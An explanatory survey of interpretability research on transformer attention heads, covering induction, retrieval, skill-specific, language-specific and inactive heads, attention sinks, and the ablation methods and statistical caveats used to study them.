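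Removing induction heads without sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads did. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size. Zero ablation, and replacing a head's output with that of another random head, led to the same conclusions.

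The comparison favours function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their causal effect on tasks much like the test tasks, but chose induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Still, the result is good evidence that a larger model can learn a task from examples without most of its strongest induction heads, as long as it keeps the few heads that also carry task information.

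This result is consistent with the 2022 ablations, which instead measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. By that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. An induction head can therefore be redundant for learning a task from examples and still help the model predict ordinary text.

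A head's layer is another possible confounder, since induction heads mostly appear in the early and middle layers and function-vector heads slightly later. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) controls for this by removing the top 2% of induction-like heads in every layer and comparing the effect with that of removing equally many random heads from the same layers.

Induction heads may also matter during training in a way that ablating a finished model can't reveal. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Accuracy at learning from examples began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had earlier scored highly for induction, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps the more complex function-vector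 mechanism develop. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

### Retrieval heads in long texts

An induction head needs an earlier occurrence of the current token, but answering a question about a long document often requires finding a passage from a description of its content. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the needle-in-a-haystack test to look for heads that do this. They inserted a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answers. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best way to enjoy San Francisco.

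They credit a head with copying a token if the token the model is generating is in the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token there. If $N$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $G_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, the retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|G_h \cap N|}{|N|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle positions. They call a head a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1.

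Only 3–6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45–73% scored zero. In a version of Llama-2-7B extended to read 80,000 tokens, 12 heads copied at least one token of the needle in every test. Weaker heads were active only for some texts or some parts of the needle, such as "eating a sandwich". Further training hardly changed which heads copied text. The scores in a base model had a correlation above 0.8 with those in versions trained for longer texts or for chat.

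Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on new needle tests below 50 out of 100. Removing random heads did much less harm. The damaged models still wrote fluently, but one recommended going to the beach when the correct answer was eating a sandwich in the park. When only the strongest heads were missing, the models often retrieved part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park, so the weaker heads seem able to do some of the retrieval.

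Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions about news articles too recent to have been in its training data. Removing retrieval heads lowered its score by as much as 23.1%, while removing random heads made no significant difference. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, removing retrieval heads had little effect when the model answered immediately, but hurt performance considerably when it wrote out its reasoning first. Written reasoning requires the model to refer back to the question and to its own earlier steps, and without these heads it tended to miss important details in the question.

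### Scoring what a head writes

The retrieval score counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. Suppose a text says that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who has been to Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and make the answer "Yuki" more probable. This doesn't raise the head's retrieval score, because the token it attends to isn't the token the model generates.

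Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score what a head adds to the residual stream. Their method, LOCOS, uses the vector $u_y$ with which the model's final step scores the answer token $y$. The contribution that a head makes to this score by attending to position $j$ is

$$\phi_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\; u_y \cdot W_O^{(h)} v_j$$

A head can attend strongly to the right place and still contribute nothing if the vector it adds is at right angles to $u_y$. In one illustration, a head with an attention weight of 0.30 contributes almost nothing, while a head with a weight of 0.08 contributes 1.3.

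Some heads favour the answer wherever they attend, for instance because it is a common word. To cancel this out, LOCOS subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text as long as the needle would contribute on average:

$$S_t = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{n}{T - n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

where $n$ is the needle's length and $T$ the length of the whole text. If a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, the average for 12 ordinary tokens is 0.23, and the head scores about 4.5. The final score is an average over many answers.

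Gema and colleagues tested the method on NoLiMa, a needle-in-a-haystack benchmark whose questions require an inference like the one about Paris. They kept the weights frozen and replaced each selected head's query with its average, so the head could no longer adjust its attention to suit the text. (An appendix describes setting the queries to zero instead, which would spread the head's attention evenly.) The heads still passed on values, so this is milder than zeroing their outputs.

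The model Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before any removal on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. These were its scores on 800 new questions after the removal of heads chosen in three ways:

| Heads removed | LOCOS | Retrieval score, literal needles | Retrieval score, NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.321 | 0.406 | 0.428 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.292 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues finds some heads that matter here but misses many others. It detects almost no heads on NoLiMa, where the top head averaged 0.03, compared with 0.97 on literal needles.

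To check whether the score of zero meant that the model had stopped working altogether, Gema and colleagues also tested it on naming the country a city belongs to, answering popular trivia questions, and adding and subtracting two numbers. Accuracy on these control tasks stayed near its original level, so the removed heads are evidently not needed for recalling facts or for simple arithmetic. But the questions are very short, so they can't rule out a more general problem with long texts.

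Removing the same 50 heads did reduce Qwen3-8B's accuracy on other long-text tasks. It fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on two BABILong tasks, which involve tracking objects as characters move them. Removing random heads changed neither score by more than 0.05.

The result is arguably circular, because LOCOS selects heads that promote the correct answer, and removing them is bound to make that answer less likely. To address this, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as promoting the answer from positions outside the needle. Performance stayed near its original level. This only partly answers the objection, because a score can also be negative when a head attends to the needle and makes the answer less likely, and removing such a head would not be expected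 to hurt performance.

Another control kept the comparison between needle and ordinary text but used attention weights alone. On Qwen3-8B, removing the 50 heads it chose cut the model's score to 0.148, so much of the improvement over the retrieval score comes from the comparison and from dropping the requirement that tokens match. Accounting for what heads output, as LOCOS does, made the method more dependable across the six models tested, though not in every case. On Gemma-3-27B, removing 20 heads cut the score to 0.118 when they were chosen by attention alone, but only to 0.369 when they were chosen by LOCOS.

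Removing the heads that LOCOS selects also harmed literal retrieval in five of the six models, so these heads aren't a separate system for inference. They may not each be important individually, either. When Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of Qwen3-8B by restoring one head at a time in a run where the needle was missing or scrambled, only two of the top ten heads were also in the LOCOS top ten. They recommend treating the LOCOS heads as a group that is critical together. LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so it can miss heads whose contribution depends on processing in later layers.

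### How many heads copying depends on

Even for literal copying, the clearest heads may account for only part of a model's ability. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) gave models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower the average loss was on the second block than on the first. In GPT-2 small, the loss fell from 12.61 nats to 0.21, a copying gain of 12.40 nats.

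To find groups of heads that might work together, Wang used only the model's weights. If $W$ is the matrix with which one head writes to the residual stream and $R$ a matrix with which a later head reads from it, their coupling is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coupling is zero if the later head can't read anything that the earlier one writes. A clustering algorithm then sorted GPT-2 small's strongly coupled heads into five groups. One group of 30 contained all five of the clearest induction heads, which Wang had identified separately by their attention, and also the main previous-token head.

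Wang removed parts of this group by mean ablation, with the weights frozen. For comparison, each test had five random sets containing the same number of heads in every layer:

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Copying gain destroyed | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Main previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
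| Other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Group without the five induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Removing the main previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the 24 other heads destroyed 13.5%, which is within the range of the random sets. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%. Some of the 24 can probably stand in for the previous-token head, so copying fails only when they are removed too. GPT-2's second route to induction could be one such substitute, although Wang did not test that. Removing only the previous-token head would have made it look nearly redundant.

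The percentages depend on measuring copying by loss. Removing the five induction heads raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 81% to about 1 in 2,000. This is still far higher than the 1 in 300,000 for tokens in the first block, which is why 39% of the gain remains. The five heads might well look more important than 60.8% suggests if copying were measured by how often the model's top guess is right.

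The same comparison in six models gave very different results for the five clearest heads:

| Model | Heads in the group | Five clearest heads | Whole group | Random, same layers | Random, outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
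| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The last two columns are medians over five random sets, each the same size as the whole group. A figure above 100% means the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one.

GPT-2-medium provides the clearest evidence against the idea that a few heads explain copying. With its five clearest induction heads removed, the model still gave the typical repeated token a probability of about 54%. Removing the group of 47 heads eliminated nearly all of the gain, while removing either kind of random set had little effect.

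In three of the other models, the random controls are too weak to support a similar conclusion. Removing 32 random heads from GPT-Neo also destroyed most of its copying, and Wang does not count that model as evidence. In GPT-2-large, the group is a quarter of all heads, and removing random sets of that size also did considerable damage. Removing the group itself raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which left the model barely usable for any task.

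The group in Pythia-2.8B includes more than half the heads in 17 of the model's layers, which leaves too few other heads for a control from the same layers. Half of the heads in the "same layers" control came from the group itself, and removing that set destroyed 90.5% of the gain. Removing the control heads from outside the group destroyed only 2.9%, but those heads were spread differently over the layers, so the experiment can't separate the importance of the group's heads from the importance of the layers they are in.

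The GPT-2 small ablations are well controlled, but the group of 30 heads isn't devoted entirely to copying. Removing all 30 raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 for the five induction heads. Some of the heads may copy text when the usual induction heads are missing, and others may supply information that any copying head needs. Wang attributes the large combined effect to redundancy, but the ablations don't show which heads copy and which supply information.

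## Heads on which one skill depends

Copying heads have a recognizable attention pattern, so researchers know roughly what to look for, but nobody knows in advance what pattern to expect from a head that helps with word problems or code. Researchers can still find such heads by switching heads off and checking which removals lower performance. Testing them one at a time takes a full evaluation per head, and a model with 8 billion parameters has about a thousand heads.

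Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removed many heads at a time and used the results to infer which ones mattered. In some models, zeroing five heads destroyed most of the ability to solve school mathematics problems but lowered general test scores by only about one point. Others have used similar searches to find heads whose removal improves a skill, but in those searches it is much easier to mistake luck for a real effect.

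### Finding heads from group removals

Each evaluation zeroes a random group of heads, with all weights frozen, and records the model's accuracy $y_i$ on the task. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if evaluation $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \epsilon_i$$

where $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy, $x_j$ is the change from removing head $j$, and $\epsilon_i$ is everything the sum leaves out. With fewer evaluations $M$ than heads $N$, many different sets of effects fit the data equally well. Bair and colleagues choose among them with the Lasso, a regression that penalizes the total size of the effects:

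$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\; \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

The heads with the most negative estimates are the ones the task seems to depend on.

The method relies on two assumptions. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the task, which is why it makes sense to prefer the smallest set of effects. Additivity means that removing a group does about as much damage as the separate removals added together. (This often fails when heads can stand in for one another.)

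Suppose a model has nine heads and 80% accuracy, and six evaluations give these results:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 80% |
| 4, 5, 6 | 50% |
| 7, 8, 9 | 80% |
| 1, 4, 7 | 80% |
| 2, 5, 8 | 50% |
| 3, 6, 9 | 80% |

One explanation is that removing head 5 lowers the score by 30 points and no other head matters. Another is that removing head 2 or head 4 lowers it by 30 points each, while removing head 1 raises it by 30. Both fit the data perfectly, but the absolute effects add up to 30 points in the first and 90 in the second, so the Lasso picks the first, using six evaluations instead of nine.

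The method saves more evaluations in larger models. In the idealized theory of compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal with few non-zero entries from few measurements, the number of evaluations needed grows in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$, where $k$ of the $N$ heads matter. Doubling the number of heads therefore adds only a few evaluations. For mathematics in Llama 3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 evaluations for 1,024 heads. Each evaluation removed about 20 heads, so every head was removed about twice, as in the example.

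The figure of "up to 50 times" fewer evaluations comes from a comparison with a greedy search, which tests every head, removes the worst, and repeats this until it has removed five. That takes 5,120 evaluations. Testing each head once takes 1,024, about ten times as many as the 100 group removals. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the five heads found by group removals lowered the model's score by 48.4 points, compared with 47.9 for single tests and 55.4 for the greedy search. On rhyming, the greedy search did much better, finding heads whose removal lowered the score by 59.3 points instead of 34.5.

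These counts leave out the evaluations needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying three numbers of groups and three group sizes. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once, so the method saves evaluations only for someone who already knows which settings work.

### What five heads can do

Bair and colleagues tested six models on GSM8K, writing short Python programs (MBPP), rhyming, and swearing. They measured swearing by counting swear words in answers to prompts that invite them. This table gives the average change in percentage points after zeroing the top five heads for each skill. The figures in brackets are the change in average accuracy on four general benchmarks.

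| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | −22.8 (−1.0) | −6.9 (−1.2) | −73.0 (−1.5) | −32.7 (−0.5) |
| Llama 3.2-3B | −40.8 (−1.3) | −10.4 (−1.0) | −36.0 (−1.2) | −20.1 (−0.7) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −40.6 (−1.0) | −11.7 (−0.7) | −80.0 (−0.5) | −18.3 (−2.7) |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | −31.7 (−0.7) | −49.0 (−1.8) | −21.8 (−0.1) | −17.4 (−0.6) |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −60.5 (−1.0) | −34.9 (−3.7) | −61.2 (−0.3) | −27.7 (−3.6) |
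| Qwen 2.5-14B | −23.3 (−0.2) | −36.0 (−2.2) | −32.6 (−1.4) | −30.1 (−2.6) |

Qwen 2.5-7B had the largest loss on a standard benchmark, falling 60.5 points on GSM8K, from 82.6% to 22.1%. Qwen 2.5-14B could no longer solve any of the programming problems. In Llama 3.1-8B, removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6.0 points on average. Mean ablation of the mathematics heads lowered accuracy nearly as much as zeroing them (36.3 points compared with 40.6), so most of the loss isn't an artefact of zeroing. The swearing results are the least reliable, since they come from only 12 prompts and varied by up to 30 points between runs.

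In Llama 3.1-8B, the heads found on GSM8K also matter for plain arithmetic. Removing them lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, and removing the heads found on that test lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. In Llama 3.2-1B, removing the GSM8K heads lowered arithmetic accuracy only from 51.7% to 49.7%. Those heads may do something else that word problems require.

Bair and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that skills are more localized in larger models. Rhyming in the Llama models shows the opposite trend, and the largest Qwen model lost less on GSM8K than the two smaller ones. Measuring losses in points also makes localization look weaker in models with lower original scores. As a share of the original GSM8K score, Llama 3.2-1B lost over two-thirds and Llama 3.1-8B about half.

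Two heads in the middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B account for most of its loss on GSM8K. Removing only those two caused a 35% drop. Earlier work on arithmetic, which Bair and colleagues cite, had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Two unrelated methods therefore picked the same two heads out of 1,024, which is unlikely to be luck.

The other three heads are much less certain. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average half of the top two heads identified by testing heads one at a time, and a third of the top five. Bair and colleagues remove five partly to allow for such misses, so the heads on each list are not necessarily the five that perform a skill.

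The skill heads are also far from sufficient. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept a skill's heads and zeroed most of the others, and the model performed poorly. For example, a head that passes on the second number in a sum is of little use if no other part of the model adds the numbers. The results therefore identify heads whose removal easily breaks a skill, but these may be only a small part of what the model uses to carry it out.

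### Universal heads

The searches also found heads in the first two layers whose removal damages many skills at once, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. Removing one of them from Llama 3.1-8B cut accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to 1.2%, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 68.0% to 23.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Without that head, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and it answered every MBPP problem with the same prime-checking function.

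The term "universal" is a little too strong, because removing another of these heads destroyed GSM8K performance just as thoroughly but changed the MMLU score by only 0.2 points.

Bair and colleagues excluded universal heads from the lists before measuring how specific the skill heads were. This is reasonable for finding specialized heads, but it means that the small changes in brackets partly reflect the filtering. The boundary between universal and skill heads also isn't sharp. One list of GSM8K heads for Qwen 2.5-7B includes head 25 of the first layer, which is also on the model's rhyming list. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed heads one at a time from the same model. Its accuracy on algebra problems was 2% without head 25, and also 2% without head 3 of that layer, which Bair and colleagues class as universal.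 After most other removals, accuracy was about 94%.

A head can also be specific to a type of test instead of a skill. In Llama 3.2-3B, removing one first-layer head cut MMLU accuracy from 60.4% to about 24% and did similar damage on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell by only 1.3 points. The model probably needs this head to choose among options in the format the multiple-choice tests share, since it seems unlikely that one head holds all that knowledge and has nothing to do with mathematics. Testing a skill on several differently built benchmarks, as Bair and colleagues did for mathematics and code, guards against mistaking a head needed for a test format for one needed for the skill.

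### Heads whose removal helps

Michel and colleagues found four heads whose removal significantly raised a translation model's score, and Nam and colleagues used gates to label some heads as interfering. But if a model has hundreds of heads, some removals will raise a test score by luck. Picking the best removal and reporting its score on the same questions makes that luck look like an improvement.

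In the first experiment in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed single heads in four layers of several models and scored each version on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing one head raised accuracy on counting and probability from 63% to 79%, the best result among 48 heads. That subject has only 38 problems, so the gain is six more correct answers, which could be luck. If each removal changed whether the model was right on eight of the 38 problems, with gains and losses equally likely, the net change would typically be about three problems, and the best of 48 heads would gain about six by chance.

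The paper's main method, SPRINT, is better protected. It uses 1,500 training problems to learn which heads to remove for which kinds of question, then picks heads for new questions in a separate test set. It tries $N$ removals, and a question counts as solved if any of the $N$ answers is correct. SPRINT beat ordinary random sampling from the intact model for nearly all values of $N$, and it beat choosing at random among heads that had done well in training.

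Learning on one set and testing on another rules out simple luck in selection. But when a model gets several attempts, removing heads can help just by making the answers more varied, even if none of the altered models is better than the original. The single-attempt comparison avoids this problem, but it compares SPRINT, which always takes the most probable next token, with an intact model that sampled its tokens at random. Random sampling can itself lower accuracy.

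Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, ran a cleaner test. For each model and task, they removed every head singly, kept the ten most promising, and tried all combinations of up to three of those. They fixed the best combination before testing it on questions that had played no part in the search. Accuracy before and after removal was:

| Task (test questions) | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen 2.5-3B | Llama 3.2-3B |
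|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (1,000) | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| Yes/no questions, BoolQ (3,270) | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| Sentence completion, HellaSwag (10,042) | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| Programming, MBPP (500) | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

All twelve changes are gains. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all twelve would rise about once in 4,000 tries, so the search clearly finds something real. But the programming gains of 1.6 and 1.8 points amount to eight and nine problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. SmolLM3's 131 extra correct answers in arithmetic are very unlikely to be chance. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter acknowledge that they haven't established how much the chosen heads would change with a different set of search questions.

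They also show how training could produce such heads, using a toy model that learns two tasks with a shared input $U$, which is either 1 or −1. The correct answer to the first task doesn't depend on $U$, while the correct answer to the second includes the term $2U$. The toy model must multiply $U$ by the same number in both tasks, so the best compromise is 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each. If one head carries only this term, removing it cuts the error on the first task to 0 and raises it on the second to 4.

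Nguyen, Bair and Kolter prove that, in a simplified three-head attention model, training from very small random weights puts each input's contribution almost entirely into one head. The shared input gets a head to itself with probability 4/9. A model can therefore be trained as well as possible overall and still contain a head that harms one task. The proof depends on strong simplifications, and they don't claim that it explains the gains in real models. But it is a reason to check whether removals that improve arithmetic make the model worse at other tasks, because their main results cover only the task used to choose the heads.

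In code completion, removing a few heads can help, but removing more becomes disastrous. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to predict from attention patterns whether a StarCoder2 model would complete a piece of Java code correctly. They then zeroed the heads whose patterns had most influenced the classifier's prediction, in either direction. They tested this on 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. Removing a few heads produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers, or 13.6%, when the 15-billion-parameter model predicted the end of a line. The best gain for text strings was 112.

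Removing more heads eventually made every correct answer wrong without correcting any wrong ones. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, this took between 100 and 400 removals, depending on the task and the kind of head. Removing random heads caused only a gradual decline, so the classifier identifies heads that matter. But zeroing the heads that pointed towards a correct answer helped much as zeroing those that pointed towards a wrong one did. The ranking therefore doesn't separate helpful heads from harmful ones.

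The equal mix of right and wrong completions also exaggerates the benefit. Suppose a removal corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. On Katzy and colleagues' sample, that is a net gain of 200 answers in 2,000. In ordinary use, where a model might be right 80% of the time, the same removal would correct 6 answers in every 100 and spoil 8, a net loss of 2.

### Heads for one language

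Some heads specialize in a language. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, looked for them with a variant of Michel and colleagues' gradient score, computed on Wikipedia text in one language $c$ at a time:

$$\text{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in c}\left[\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| \cdot \mathbb{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} < 0\right)\right]$$

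The last factor is 1 when the head lowers the loss on a text and 0 otherwise. Unlike the original score, this score is therefore zero for a head that always raises the loss.

For each language, they zeroed the top 2% of heads, leaving out any that scored highly in every language. Perplexity in the multilingual model Aya-23-8B changed as follows:

| Heads removed | English | Chinese | Hindi | Vietnamese |
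|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.18 | 8.66 | 2.89 | 6.38 |
| Random | 8.26 | 8.94 | 2.92 | 6.42 |
| The language's own | 9.57 | 14.1 | 4.08 | 8.90 |

Performance in almost every language fell most when the model lost that language's own heads, but the model retained some ability in each. English was affected least of the four languages, with perplexity rising by 17%, compared with 63% for Chinese.

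The heads that scored highly in every language resemble universal heads. They made up about 1% of all heads in Aya and 5% in Llama 3.2-3B. Removing them lowered the average score for summarizing news articles from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, and sometimes made the models repeat themselves or write nonsense. Removing random heads changed the averages by less than one point.

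Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, removed heads from Aya-23-8B one at a time and tested the model on the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Some removals changed accuracy in only one language, some in both and some in neither. This is much weaker evidence, because with 384 heads and 500 questions per language, chance alone would make some heads look specific to one language. Naufil also tested only the last 12 layers, while Liu and colleagues found most of their important heads in lower layers.

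Removing language heads can also stop a model from answering in the wrong language. When Liu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to summarize news articles in other languages, it often answered in English. Only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese, and 67% of those of Spanish articles were in Spanish. Switching off a small share of the English heads raised both figures to 100%, and the quality score for Vietnamese rose from 50.2 to 80.3. They used only 100 articles per language, but the effect is far too large to be chance. It resembles the conflict in the toy model, since heads that help the model write English interfere when the answer should be in Vietnamese.

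## Inactive heads and why training produces them

Heads that serve one skill or one language have little to contribute on other text, but their softmax weights must still sum to one, so they can't attend to nothing. In trained models, they mostly put this weight on an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention although it carries little meaning. The sink is usually the first token, which in many models is a special marker for the start of the text. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the sink can be inactive on that input, meaning its output is so small that zeroing it barely changes the result.

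Inactivity partly explains why so many heads look redundant. But a head can be inactive on one text and critical on another, so finding it inactive once is weak evidence that it can be removed safely.

### How a sink shrinks a head's output

When a head finds nothing relevant in the text, three things happen in order:

1. The first token's key matches almost any query, so it gets a much higher score than the other tokens.
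2. Softmax turns that score into a weight close to one.
3. The first token's value is close to zero, so the weighted average is close to zero too.

Suppose a head gives the first token an attention weight of 0.95, and that token's value vector has length 0.01. The other tokens share the remaining 0.05 of the weight and have value vectors of length 1. Even if all the value vectors point the same way, the head's output has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.06. If all the weight went to the other tokens instead, the length could be up to 1.

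In a long text, the first token needs a high score to get most of the weight. If 999 other tokens each score 0, it needs a score of about 9.9 to get 95%. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied where such scores come from in Llama 3-8B in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. The first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens, which by itself would lower its scores. But they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which raises the scores by more than the short length lowers them.

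The first token is a convenient attention sink because every later position can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its key and value are the same whatever text follows. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama and Mistral models a sequence of one repeated token, every position had the same vectors and the sink disappeared.

To count heads with a sink, they average the attention that a head gives to the first token over all $T$ positions in a text:

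$$s_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha^{(h)}_{t,1}$$

With texts of 64 tokens and a threshold of 0.3, 99% of the heads in Llama 3-8B have a sink, as do 92% in Llama 2-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. These heads can't all be inactive, because a head that barely passes the threshold still gives about 70% of its attention to other tokens. Even a score of 0.8 is ambiguous, because a head could get it by attending only to the sink at four positions out of five and doing important work at the fifth.

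### Dormant on one text, active on another

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of switching in a model with one head and one feed-forward block. The model was trained on sequences of characters in which each character usually depended only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character was instead a copy of the one before the trigger. The feed-forward block learned the ordinary character pairs, and the head learned the copying. The head attended to the preceding character at a trigger and everywhere else to the start marker, whose value vector had become tiny.

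Zeroing the head made the model's predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but did not change its other predictions, so the head was indispensable at some positions in a sequence and inactive at the rest.

Guo and colleagues found a similar head in Llama 2-7B (head 25 of layer 16, counting from zero). On Wikipedia articles it attends mostly to the first token, and zeroing it hardly changes the loss. On code from GitHub it attends to other tokens, and zeroing it raises the loss considerably. A pruning method that scored heads on encyclopedia text would probably rank this head near the bottom, and the pruned model would be worse at code. They picked this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret, and they report that many others also change with the text in ways that are harder to describe.

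In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B with an even narrower trigger. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the apostrophe's is the longest and the start marker's is the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

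### What the first token does for the model

It would be natural to conclude that the attention going to the first token is wasted. Barbero and colleagues argue that it protects the model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer blends information across positions, and after dozens of layers the vectors at different positions could become too similar to be useful. They derive a limit on how much a small change to token $i$ can affect the final vector at position $j$:

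$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

A route is a sequence of positions, one per layer, along which the change could travel. $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change, and $\bar\alpha$ adds up the attention weights of all heads in a layer, with an extra term for what the residual stream carries straight ahead. A change to a later token can't reach the first token, so attention to the first token passes none of the change on. If a layer has one head and the sink takes 95% of its weight, at most 5% is left for everything else, and a route that jumps between tokens in two such layers gets a factor of at most 0.0025. (The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them.)

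Researchers tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread to other positions. The change spread much further when they left out the start marker.

If the argument is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, 46% of heads have a sink in Llama 3.1-8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. But the evidence on size is mixed. Gu and colleagues compared five families of models and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained themselves, sinks barely formed when the training texts were 128 tokens long and were common when the texts were much longer. This result also has a simpler explanation, since an inactive head has more tokens to ignore in a longer text.

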